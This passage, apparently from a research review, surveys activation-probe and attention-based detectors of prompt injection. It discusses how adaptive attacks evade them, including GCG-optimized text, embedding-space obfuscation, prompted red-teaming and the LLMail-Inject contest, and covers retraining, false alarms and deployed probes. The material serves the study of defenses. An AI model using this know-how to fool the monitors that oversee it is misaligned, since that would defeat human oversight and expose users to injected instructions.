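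The attack got past Phi-3's layer-15 and layer-23 probes even though their thresholds were, if anything, too strict. On clean inputs, the layer-15 probe raised a false alarm 22% of the time and the layer-23 probe 20% of the time. Both had excellent ROC AUCs, but a probe can reliably rank poisoned inputs above clean ones and still have a badly placed threshold.

Rahman and Alouani define a successful adaptive attack as one that evades the probes and leaves the injected instruction effective, but their tables count only evasion. The 93.91% and 99.63% are shares of poisoned inputs that the probes misclassified, and the tables don't show how many of those inputs would have made the model carry out the injected task. The success rate under their definition can't be higher than these figures, and it could be a lot lower.

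One reason to expect a lower rate is that optimized text can interfere with the instruction it accompanies. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* reports that text optimized with GCG to make Qwen3-4B obey injections more often instead reduced the share it obeyed from 28% to 10%. That text was not optimized to evade a detector, but text optimized for evasion could have a similar effect.

It is also unclear whether fooling the probe means the detector has failed. If the added text stops the model from registering the injected instruction, the activations will look clean and the attack will fail, so the probe has missed nothing that matters. If the model registers the instruction and obeys it while the activations look clean, the detector has failed. Rahman and Alouani's counts don't show which of these happened.

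### Evasion while the model still obeys

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* also includes an attack that had to keep the model obeying the injection. The researchers first looked for the layer of Qwen3-4B that most influences whether it obeys an injection. In runs where the model had obeyed, they replaced the last input token's activations at one layer with the average from runs where it had refused. This made little difference at any of the first 18 layers, but at layer 24 of 36 it made the model refuse in up to 92% of cases.

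A probe at layer 24 might be harder to evade than one elsewhere, since an attacker who disguises the activations there also risks changing the model's decision. It withstood simple disguises. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking digits, the layer 24 probe caught all of the attacks, while a probe at layer 1 caught 13%. The layer 24 probe also had a ROC AUC of 0.993 in a difficult test where the harmless inputs used the vocabulary of injections.

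The researchers then gave an attacker white-box access and used GCG to lower the layer-24 probe's score while keeping the model compliant. Recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 1.000 to 0.475. The study reports that the model kept complying but doesn't give a rate. This is better evidence against activation probes than Rahman and Alouani's higher figures, because the attack was also optimized to keep the model compliant. But the probe still caught nearly half of the attacks.

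Another result from the same study may help explain why evasion was possible at such an influential layer. The researchers repeated the replacement at layer 24 but changed the activations along only a few directions. Changing them along one direction made the model refuse in 33% of cases, and changing them along eight did so in 81%, compared with about 90% for a full replacement. The model's decision therefore seems to depend on several directions, whereas a linear probe measures only one. An attacker may be able to move the activations along the probe's direction while leaving enough of the others unchanged that the model still obeys.

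The study also ran the evasive text through a separate text classifier from Protect AI, whose recall fell only slightly, from 0.625 to 0.600. (All four recall figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test set of 40 attacks. If so, the classifier caught just one fewer.) Nobody had optimized the text against this classifier, so the result doesn't show that text classifiers are more robust than probes. When Nasr and colleagues did attack a Protect AI filter, it failed at least 90% of the time. The result does suggest that an attacker facing both detectors would have to fool each of them deliberately. How much the second detector helps a defender depends on how well it works, and this one missed 37.5% of the attacks even before the text was optimized.

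Most of the study's attacks were direct injections, placed in the user's own message to a model playing a customer-service assistant for a made-up company. The results may not carry over to an agent that reads email. In a separate experiment on agents running Mistral-7B, a probe distinguished tampered tool results from clean ones perfectly, but a probe that predicted whether the agent would obey the injected instructions had a ROC AUC of 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54, close to chance, on another.

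### Detectors that did better in their designers' own tests

Two newer detectors held up better against adaptive attacks, but in both cases their designers ran the tests.

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a logistic-regression probe to the last token's residual stream, much as TaskTracker does, but without a "before" measurement. The probe uses activations from the retrieved text alone, taken at the layer that gave the best accuracy on validation data. The default model is Llama-3.1-8B, which can run as a separate detector when the agent's own activations are inaccessible. In ordinary tests, PIShield wrongly flagged an average of 0.5% of clean inputs and missed 1.4% of injections. Zou and colleagues then gave an attacker white-box access to both the model and the probe, and required each attack to evade the probe and still work. They report few misses and conclude that PIShield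 remains effective.

PIShield's better result than TaskTracker's is more likely due to how it was tested than to its design. Both apply a linear classifier to the last token, and PIShield is in one respect easier to attack. Its input doesn't include the user's request, so an attacker with the weights can calculate an email's exact score. But Zou and colleagues asked more of the attacker than Rahman and Alouani did, by counting only attacks that also worked as injections. Zou and colleagues' search may also have been too weak, a problem Tramèr and colleagues found in the original tests of most of the image defenses they retested. An attack on PIShield by another team would help show which explanation is right.

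Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, read attention instead of the residual stream. Each attention head spreads a fixed total of attention over the earlier tokens, and BASIS records how the last input token's attention divides between the developer's instructions and the untrusted data. For each head it calculates:

ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

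The ratio is near 1 when a head attends mostly to the instructions and near 0 when it attends mostly to the data. BASIS feeds the ratios from all the heads to two linear probes. One predicts whether the data contains an injection, and the other predicts whether the model is about to follow it. BASIS blocks an input only if both probes fire, so that an assistant can still summarize an email whose injection would have failed anyway.

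Qin and colleagues found that 0.6% of all attacks succeeded end to end when the attacker didn't adapt. They also ran four adaptive tests in which the attacker could see the probes' scores. No attack succeeded in three of these tests, but 24% succeeded in the other, which targeted the probe that predicts obedience.

That weak spot exists partly because BASIS needs both probes to fire, so an attacker has to fool only the easier one. That may well be the probe that predicts obedience, given how poorly obedience was predicted in the agent experiment on Mistral-7B. Blocking every detected injection would remove this weakness, but the defender would go back to rejecting emails that the model could have handled safely.

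### What happened to probes for harmful requests

Researchers have tested activation probes more thoroughly on harmful requests, such as a user asking how to make a weapon, than on prompt injection. With harmful requests, the attacker is the user, and the probe looks for harmfulness rather than for instructions placed where only data should be. Both settings use the same kind of probe, so the results are relevant to injection detectors, but only by analogy.

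Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs, and counted an attack as effective only if the model also gave a harmful answer. Some probes read the last token of the user's prompt, and others read every token of the model's answer. They also tested anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activations look like and flag unusual ones.

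The better probes, which used logistic regression or small neural networks, usually caught 90% or more of ordinary jailbreaks, even though Bailey and colleagues had trained them on harmful requests without any jailbreaks.

Attacks aimed at the probes were far more effective. An attacker with white-box access and direct control of the input vectors often reduced a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time. A single set of vectors worked on requests that Bailey and colleagues had not used to find it. They report that the same approach evaded probes on a model trained with Circuit Breakers.

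No user could type those vectors, so Bailey and colleagues also tried attacks made of real tokens. The attacker had gray-box access, which meant seeing the model's output probabilities and the probe's score but no gradients. These attacks lowered the recall of every probe tested, though less than the embedding-space attacks did. The margins of error are wide because there were only 20 requests. Each attack was built for a single request, and the team looked for one text that would work on many requests but didn't find one.

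Rahman and Alouani did find such a text for TaskTracker. If the two kinds of probe are equally easy to fool, the different results need another explanation. It could be that Rahman and Alouani's attacker had gradients and Bailey and colleagues' attacker did not. But Bailey and colleagues also required the model to do what the attacker wanted, which may matter more. Finding a text that only evades a linear classifier is easier than finding one that also controls the model's answer.

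In 2024, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues emphasized how many kinds of detector failed. In the version of their paper published at ICLR (2026), they still find that white-box attackers can reduce recall from 100% to 0% with a 90% jailbreak rate. But they add that some probe designs are more robust than others, and that better design can reduce this weakness, though not remove it.

### Attackers who can't see the detector

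The attacks so far depended on the detector's weights or its scores. A real attacker may have neither, but can often build a substitute, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors. Bailey and colleagues tested how well an attack on one detector works against another:

- Attacks on logistic-regression probes also fooled small neural networks.
- Attacks on probes that read the model's answer also fooled probes that read only the prompt, but not the other way around.
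- Attacks on the supervised probes did not fool the anomaly detectors.
- Attacks on an anomaly detector did fool the probes that read the prompt.

Bailey and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation, which they call speculative. An attack on a probe only has to cross the probe's decision boundary, so it can produce very unusual activations that an anomaly detector will flag. An attack on an anomaly detector has to produce activations similar to those of ordinary harmless inputs, which a probe will also tend to classify as harmless. If they are right, hiding the type of detector would not protect against an attacker who makes the activations look as normal as possible. However, these were embedding-space attacks, and the localization study's text attack had little effect on a quite different kind of detector.

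Attackers can sometimes succeed without gradients or a substitute. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) used an ordinary language model to look for mistakes in a probe that flags high-stakes conversations. The attacking model received a description of the probe and feedback on its earlier attempts, but had no access to activations. It found patterns in the probe's mistakes. For example, legal boilerplate made the probe flag a cheap purchase as high-stakes, and the probe missed high-stakes administrative tasks written up as routine procedures. The probe was not an injection detector, and finding a few patterns of error is a much weaker result than reducing recall to zero. But the inputs that caused the mistakes were in plain language that a person could understand and reuse, whereas GCG often produces nonsense strings.

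### The price of hiding

Hiding a model's activations from a detector may make an attack less effective. Jailbreaks are a poor test of this, because almost any detailed answer to a harmful request counts as a success. Bailey and colleagues therefore used a task whose answers a computer can check, writing SQL database queries. They trained probes to detect when Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, was writing SQL, then searched for input vectors that would let the model write SQL without the probes detecting it.

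Recall fell to nearly zero, and almost all of the model's answers still contained SQL. But when Bailey and colleagues ran the queries on a test database, more of them returned the wrong results. Accuracy dropped further as the attacker had to fool probes at more of the model's 26 layers. The drop was somewhat larger with probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The ICLR version calls the drop in accuracy an "obfuscation tax".

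Monitoring many layers is more useful for degrading the behavior an attacker is trying to hide than for catching the attack outright. Rahman and Alouani's text fooled probes at five layers at once. In an experiment on an image classifier, Bailey and colleagues attacked 52 probes, one after each block of the network, and reduced the accuracy of most of them to zero. In the SQL experiment, though, each additional monitored layer tended to make the hidden behavior less accurate.

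For prompt injection, how much an attack reduces the model's performance would probably depend on the injected task. A model could lose a lot of its ability and still send a one-word confirmation. It would be more likely to fail if it had to search a mailbox, pick out the right document and send it to the right address. Neither Rahman and Alouani nor the localization study measured how well the model performed an injected task under attack, so the loss in performance remains untested where it would matter most for email agents.

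### Does retraining the detector help?

An obvious response to an evasive attack is to add examples of it to the detector's training data. Rahman and Alouani did this for the Phi-3 probes. They generated evasive texts against the original probes, retrained the probes on activations from some of these texts, and tested them on ten held-out texts. The original probes had caught almost none of the inputs containing these ten texts. When all five retrained probes had to flag an input, they caught between 79.79% and 99.41% of the inputs, depending on the text. When only three had to flag it, they caught at least 98.81% for every text.

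The retrained probes also raised more false alarms. When at least three probes had to agree, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged rose from 5.7% to 14.8%. The layer 0 probe did worst, flagging 99.8% of clean inputs. The strictest count for the held-out attacks was therefore the same with or without it.

Rahman and Alouani also tried a method that needed less compute, which altered the recorded activations directly without putting any evasive text through the model. The resulting probes caught between 1% and 49% of the held-out attacks on the strictest count, and 82% of clean inputs were wrongly flagged by a majority of the probes. Rahman and Alouani think the altered activations were too different from any that real text produces. Training on embedding-style attacks may therefore prepare a detector for activations that no email will ever cause.

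The held-out texts came from the same search as the training texts, and that search had targeted the old probes. Catching them shows that the new probes learned to recognize this family of attacks, but not that they would withstand a new attack. Rahman and Alouani report that they attacked the retrained probes directly, from several starting points, and found them "extremely resistant", but they give no figures. A reader therefore can't judge whether no text can evade the probes or GCG's search just failed to find one that does.

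Bailey and colleagues ran a much longer contest, with more than 70 rounds. In each round, the attacker found new input vectors that fooled the current probe and jailbroke the model, and the defender then retrained the probe on every attack so far. The retrained probe always caught all the earlier attacks, but the attacker was still finding new ones that it missed when the contest ended. The attacks kept jailbreaking the model at a high rate when the probe was a small neural network. Against an ensemble of linear probes, their success rate was erratic and averaged around 50%. Bailey and colleagues saw no clear sign that the defender was improving, but they can't rule out that the attacker would eventually have stopped finding attacks that worked.

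The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they differ in almost every respect.

| | Rahman and Alouani | Bailey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| What the probe detects | An injected task | A harmful request |
| Type of probe | Logistic regression on before-and-after differences | A small neural network, or an ensemble of linear probes, on the last prompt token |
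| Attacker's access | White-box, limited to real text | White-box, with direct control of the input vectors |
| Rounds of retraining | One | More than 70 |
| Did the attack also have to work on the model? | Not measured | Yes |
| Outcome | Caught about 80–99% of held-out attacks on the strictest count; resisted direct attack, without figures | Attacker still won |

The type of probe is unlikely to explain the difference in outcomes, since Bailey and colleagues' neural network could draw more complicated boundaries than logistic regression and was still evaded. The models are also similar in size and age. The attackers' access is a more plausible explanation. Rahman and Alouani's attacker was limited to activations that real text can produce, whereas Bailey and colleagues' was not. Under that limit, a probe that has learned to recognize GCG's usual results may leave the search no obvious way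 to evade it.

Both results could therefore be correct. Many activations that fool a retrained probe probably exist, as Bailey and colleagues found, but the text that would produce them may be rare or hard to find with GCG. In that case, retraining makes attacks harder until someone finds a better search method. The AI-designed attacks in *Claudini* suggest that this may not take long.

Bailey and colleagues made attacks slower by retraining the model instead of the probe. They kept a logistic-regression probe fixed and adjusted the model until the probe again detected the attacks that had fooled it. An embedding-space attack on the original model took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to reduce the probe's recall to zero and jailbreak the model 95% of the time. The attack took about ten hours on the adjusted model and the jailbreak rate was only 35%, but recall still fell to zero.

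No one has published a test that puts a retrained injection probe through repeated rounds of text attacks and counts only the emails the agent obeyed. Until someone does, Rahman and Alouani's retrained probes are best treated as a good defense against evasive texts that resemble those already seen.

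## How well do activation detectors hold up against human attackers and unfamiliar text?

Rahman and Alouani's attacker had the weights of TaskTracker's probes and gradients to guide the attack. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant has neither, but can rewrite the email after each failure and may think of approaches that a token search would never find. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran *LLMail-Inject* to test what such people could do, and included TaskTracker among the defenses.

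### The contest

The 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message that its user hadn't asked for. They made 461,640 submissions, 370,724 in a first phase between December 2024 and February 2025 and the rest in a second phase in March and April 2025.

Each challenge in the first phase combined one of four email scenarios with one of two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and one of five defenses:

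- Spotlighting, which marks the retrieved text as data and tells the model to ignore any instructions in it
- Prompt Shield, a text classifier from Microsoft
- A language model that judges whether an email contains an injection
- TaskTracker
- All of these together

Participants knew how each defense worked. After every attempt, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether a detector had flagged it, whether the assistant had called its mail tool, and whether that call had the right address and content. They saw no scores or gradients, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

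The user's request was the same in every attempt at a given scenario, so participants didn't face the unknown requests that TaskTracker's designers had counted on to hinder attackers.

In another respect, the contest was harder for attackers than an attack on a single model. TaskTracker read the activations of a Phi model even when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini, whose activations are not public. An email then had to produce harmless-looking activations in Phi while getting GPT-4o-mini to act on it.

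### How often people beat TaskTracker

In the scenario that the organizers designed to be hardest, the user asks about a budget and the assistant retrieves the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email has to be among them, get past the defense, and make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email. The table shows what share of the teams that tried this against GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded. It also shows the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success, across all four scenarios.

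| Defense | Teams that succeeded, hardest scenario | Average failed attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 17% | Not reported |

TaskTracker did better than the text classifier and worse than the judge, and the same order held across the four GPT-4o-mini scenarios combined. The size of the differences is less certain. Abdelnabi and colleagues report percentages of teams but not the counts, though the unrounded percentages are consistent with 11 of 25 teams for TaskTracker and 7 of 22 for the judge. If the groups were that small, the 95% interval for TaskTracker would run from about 27% to 63%, which includes the classifier's 60%.

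The averages in the last column are also rough. The spread around TaskTracker's average of 159 attempts is 519, so most teams must have needed far fewer and a handful far more. The average excludes teams that gave up, and teams that had already solved one challenge could reuse a working approach on the next. Even so, a few hundred attempts is little protection against an attacker who can automate them.

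The organizers strengthened the defenses for the second phase. They built TaskTracker on newer models, improved the judge's instructions, warned the assistant about injections and blocked emails that resembled attacks from the first phase. After these changes, no team beat all the defenses together on GPT-4o-mini. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell how much TaskTracker contributed to that result, and teams still beat it when it was the only detector. For a scenario with just two emails, a second-phase leaderboard lists 13 to 19 solutions against TaskTracker with Phi-3 as the assistant and 3 to 5 with GPT-4o-mini, depending on which model TaskTracker used. Against the judge, it lists 6 solutions with Phi-3 and 3 with GPT-4o-mini.

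### Why replayed attacks are weaker evidence

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on saved emails that had made the assistant call its mail tool. On 25,323 such emails from the first phase, TaskTracker's recall was 76.1% with Phi-3, 88.1% with Phi-4 and 94.9% with Phi-3.5. On 3,688 from the second phase, it was 89.6%, 99.8% and 99.1%. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of the first-phase emails and 42.5% of the second-phase emails, while the judge caught 99.4% and 96.5%.

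The classifier did worse on the second phase's emails while TaskTracker did better, possibly because the second phase blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks and so pushed participants toward new wording. New wording affects a text classifier more than a tool that detects an extra task.

These figures make TaskTracker look stronger than the live contest did. In a replay, attackers can't revise an email after the detector catches it. Participants also wrote many of the saved emails for challenges that didn't use TaskTracker, and those from the first phase predate its newer versions. With Phi-4, TaskTracker missed only about 7 of the 3,688 second-phase emails. Yet in one scenario alone, the leaderboard lists 13 solutions against that version with Phi-3 as the assistant and 3 with GPT-4o-mini. The counts can't be compared exactly because the replay used its own alarm threshold, but live attackers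 did get past a detector that caught nearly all the saved emails.

The replay is more useful for seeing whether detectors miss the same attacks. TaskTracker with Phi-3 and the original text classifier together caught 89.0% of the first phase's emails. They would have caught 90.5% if their misses were unrelated, so the misses were nearly independent. An attacker who sees both verdicts can try to evade both detectors, but an email that evades one by luck will probably not evade the other.

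### Did hiding make the emails less effective?

Undetected emails triggered the mail tool 4% of the time, compared with 19% for flagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this to mean that evading detection made attacks less effective. Participants sent some emails just to see how the defenses reacted, but these can't explain the whole gap. About 20% of the unique labeled emails from the first phase were unclear or not injections. Even if the same share of all submissions were harmless and the detectors flagged none of them, the remaining unflagged emails would have triggered the tool only about 7% of the time.

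A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Spotlighting challenges had no detector, so every email sent to them counted as undetected. With Phi-3, almost none of those emails worked in three of the four scenarios, possibly because the model couldn't handle the marked-up text. Those failures were unrelated to evading a detector. Bailey and colleagues' experiment with SQL queries is better evidence that evasion reduces performance, because it compared the same task with and without evasion.

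### What a probe learns from its training data

Participants in *LLMail-Inject* looked for attacks that a detector would miss. A detector can also fail by flagging harmless text, and three studies from October 2026 suggest that many injection detectors respond to something other than the injection.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined linear probes on six open-weight models running AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Researchers usually train such a probe on runs that contain an attack. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read the injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same runs. The two groups therefore also differ in where they come in the conversation and in the length of the latest tool result, which the injection increases.

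To test how much these differences revealed, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing the conversation's length and how far it had progressed, without giving it the model's activations or the text. Its ROC AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

They then compared each attack with harmless inputs from the same point in the same task. A "clean twin" is the same input without the injection. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the same formatting as the attack. They also tried harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they retrained the probes, adding clean runs and look-alikes as negative examples and attacks stripped of their formatting as positive ones. The table gives the median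 share of inputs that the probes flagged at the default threshold of 0.5.

| Input | Standard probe, familiar apps | Retrained probe, familiar apps | Standard probe, new apps | Retrained probe, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

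An operator could avoid the worst of these false alarms. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results from the training apps, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes in familiar apps, and the retrained probe flagged 2%. At that threshold, the retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of that improvement came from fitting the classifier differently, which raised the detection rate to 91% with the original training data.

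TaskTracker should be less prone to some of these errors, because its "before" and "after" measurements come from the same point in the conversation. But it responds to instructions in general, and real emails often contain them. Using the contest's thresholds, it wrongly flagged 4.0% of 1,000 emails from the public Enron collection with Phi-3 and 5.7% with Phi-4, while the text classifier flagged none. Part of TaskTracker's advantage over the classifier in the contest may therefore have come from a more sensitive threshold.

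Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier on the words in the latest tool result. With the improved training data, it separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe. AgentDojo uses only a few attack templates, which suits a method that counts words. The probe was better at catching attacks without their formatting. With thresholds set on the training apps, it also caught 82% of successful attacks in new apps, compared with 38% for the word-based classifier.

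### Detecting attempts or detecting success

A detector may detect an injection that the model ignores and miss one that the model follows. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, scored detection separately for successful and failed attacks. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and compared both kinds of attack with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. They counted an attack as successful if the model's response substantially followed the injected instruction.

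They adapted five ways of reading a model's internal state, including Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2025. Attention Tracker is based on the observation that an injection draws some attention heads away from the user's request. For each head, it calculates a focus score, the share of attention that stays on the request instead of the data, much like the ratio in BASIS. It averages these scores over a few heads, without training a probe on them, and raises an alarm if the average is too low. It chooses the heads beforehand using clean and injected examples. By default, it keeps a head only if its average focus score on clean examples, minus four standard deviations, exceeds its average on injected examples plus four standard deviations.

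The table shows the ROC AUC of each method.

| Method | What it looks for | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's request | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the agent has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
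| Role probe | Retrieved text registering as the developer's instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | Attack-related concepts the model could put into words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and the J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, while the other three were better at detecting attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognize and refuse a blatant injection, while a subtler one may leave less trace but influence the model more. They point to a similar result for BASIS, whose probe score detected the presence of an injection with a perfect ROC AUC but predicted which attacks would succeed with a ROC AUC of only 0.707.

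A detector that mostly catches failed attacks does little to protect an agent, so PIShield's scores on successful attacks are a concern. The comparison doesn't settle how good PIShield is, because Gupta and Tembey changed some of the methods to fit a common prompt format. The set of successful attacks was also unusual, since 234 of the 569 on Gemma had failed at first and worked only after the researchers rewrote them using a single recipe. A method could therefore score well by responding to that recipe's wording. The researchers rewrote the attacks to influence the model without trying to evade the detectors, so none of these figures measures resistance to evasion.

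### Attention Tracker in longer agent tasks

Hung and colleagues reported that heads chosen on one synthetic dataset would work on other kinds of data without retraining. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested that claim on agents. Attention Tracker's ROC AUC, averaged over five models, was 0.97 on a set of short, single-message injections, 0.89 on emails from *LLMail-Inject*, and 0.57, close to chance, on AgentDojo. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.83 on AgentDojo, and the other four models scored between 0.39 and 0.59.

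The AgentDojo result comes from at most 51 examples, so the exact numbers mean little, but Kawasaki and Lee found a plausible reason for the drop. In AgentDojo, the injection is inside a long, structured tool result, and the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlap. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, about 42% of the heads attended more to the user's request during an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads by design. When Kawasaki and Lee replaced its average with a linear classifier that could use every head and trained it on AgentDojo, the average ROC AUC rose to 0.94. The same classifier reached only 0.62 when trained on the synthetic data.

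Attention Tracker performed best on successful attacks among the five methods Gupta and Tembey tested, which seems to conflict with its near-chance results in Kawasaki and Lee's study. The two studies used different models, and Gupta and Tembey's prompts had a clear boundary between the task and the data. Kawasaki and Lee also didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. In Kale and Vishwanath's AgentDojo runs, agents carried out the injected task only 9% to 30% of the time. If most of Kawasaki and Lee's attacks failed too, Attention Tracker's low scores are roughly what we would expect from Gupta and Tembey's results.

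Ordinary activation probes transferred even less well. Kawasaki and Lee trained logistic-regression probes on the last layer's activations at the final input token. Probes trained on *LLMail-Inject* had a ROC AUC of 0.99 on other emails from the same dataset, but between 0.54 and 0.59 on the other three datasets. The last layer may be a poor choice, since TaskTracker and PIShield choose among layers, but the results still show that a high score on familiar data doesn't guarantee a high score on unfamiliar data.

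### Why false alarms help an attacker

None of the three studies tested attacks designed to evade a detector. Their results still matter for adaptive attackers, because false alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Kale and Vishwanath considered a system that sends each flagged tool result to a slower second check. They assumed that attacks make up 1% of tool results and that each check takes a second. At the default threshold, the standard probe would flag about 315,000 of every million tool results, which would take 88 hours to check. The retrained probe would flag 74,000, which would take 21 hours. If 88 hours is too long, the operator has to raise the threshold, which makes it easier for an attacker to stay below it.

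Attackers may also disguise injections as harmless text. If a probe can't distinguish an injection from a normal request between colleagues, the operator has to either flag much of the day's mail or let such requests through, and an injection written like one may get through too. Many of the attacks in *LLMail-Inject* read like ordinary work email.

Removing a probe's shortcuts doesn't necessarily make it harder to evade. The standard probe reacted to formatting, but it still caught 95% of unformatted attacks in new apps because it flagged almost everything. The retrained probe raised far fewer false alarms there but caught only 58% of those attacks. It ranked them above their clean twins more reliably, with a ROC AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.78, so a lower threshold would catch some of the attacks it missed. It is unknown whether the retrained probe would also do better against someone trying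 to evade it.

### Probes in deployed products

Companies already run probes in their products, though the best-documented ones, including Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes in Gemini, detect misuse rather than prompt injection. Kramár and colleagues found that unfamiliar text was a problem for misuse probes too. A standard linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of harmful requests when they came with hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code, while the probe they selected for further testing missed 3%. They chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, since real attacks are rare.

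Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise harmful requests. The selected probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a monitor, missed 21%. They call this test adaptive, but the attacking model rewrote each request only once and got no feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. Their probes work best as a low-compute first stage. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases with the most uncertain probe scores, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

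Anthropic has used a similar arrangement against misuse and jailbreaks. According to Kale and Vishwanath, 2026 work by Google DeepMind and by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic shows that putting probes in front of larger classifiers cuts costs more than tenfold.

For prompt injection itself, the main public evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. Many of the company's products run "prompt injection probes" that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The card's section on prompt injection doesn't specify whether they read activations, but Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic's probes as an example of activation probes in use. Anthropic tested them with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each scenario to get the model to follow an injected instruction. These are the results for models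 with extended thinking switched on:

| Model and setting | Successful attempts, without probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, without probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
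| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The probes reduced the share of successful attempts by about 70% for both Opus models in coding, but made less difference to Opus 4.8 in computer use and almost none to Mythos 5. If an attacker can keep trying, the number of scenarios with at least one success is more relevant, and with probes on, Shade still succeeded at least once in more than a third of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.8. The slight increases for Mythos 5 and for Opus 4.8 in computer use are probably chance differences between runs.

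Shade refined its coding attacks against earlier models and then used them on the new ones. Anthropic doesn't report whether Shade received feedback from the probes or tried to evade them. The table therefore shows how much the probes helped against a persistent attacker targeting the model, which is a weaker test than an attack that also targets the probes.

Opus 5's training seems to have mattered more than the probes. In coding, a smaller share of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without probes than against Opus 4.8 with them.

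Anthropic also offers an "auto mode" that combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In a browser test with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on. Anthropic commissioned a separate 720-run test of auto mode, which also found no successful attacks. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that worked in three or four out of five runs with auto mode on. He found a repeatable attack after hundreds of test runs had found none, but five runs are too few for a reliable success rate, and an attack on the combined system doesn't show how the probes would have done alone.

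## Does steering activations stop an attacker who knows the steering vector?

Steering adds or subtracts a vector inside the model and can stop an attack without detecting it. Attackers may well know the vector, since they can often recompute it from the published method if the model's weights are open. A useful steering defense therefore has to work even against attackers who take the vector into account.

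### Finding a direction to subtract

Many steering vectors come from a difference in means, such as the average activation at a layer in runs where the model followed an injected instruction, minus the average in runs where it resisted one:

d̂ = (μ_followed − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_followed − μ_resisted‖

μ is a group's average activation vector, and the double bars denote a vector's length. Dividing by the length makes d̂ one unit long, so it represents only a direction. Subtracting a multiple of d̂ from an activation moves it away from the "followed" average and toward the "resisted" one.

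The vector d̂ picks up every difference between the two groups. If the model mostly followed instructions in long emails and resisted them in short ones, d̂ would partly encode length. Researchers therefore try to make the groups alike in everything except the behavior they want to change.

A trained probe's weights also define a direction, but usually not the same one as the difference in means. Training finds the direction that separates the groups most reliably, even if the activations barely move along it. Russinovich prefers the difference in means for steering because it follows how the activations shift.

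### How CounterSteer builds and applies its vector

Russinovich fits a separate vector for each model, in five steps:

1. **Paired episodes.** He builds sets of agent tasks that differ only in chosen features of the injected instruction, such as how much authority it claims. For gpt-oss-20b, 24 samples in 24 variants each gave 576 episodes. He averages the activations over the injected tokens and removes the average for each sample, so that the topic of the email doesn't affect the vector.
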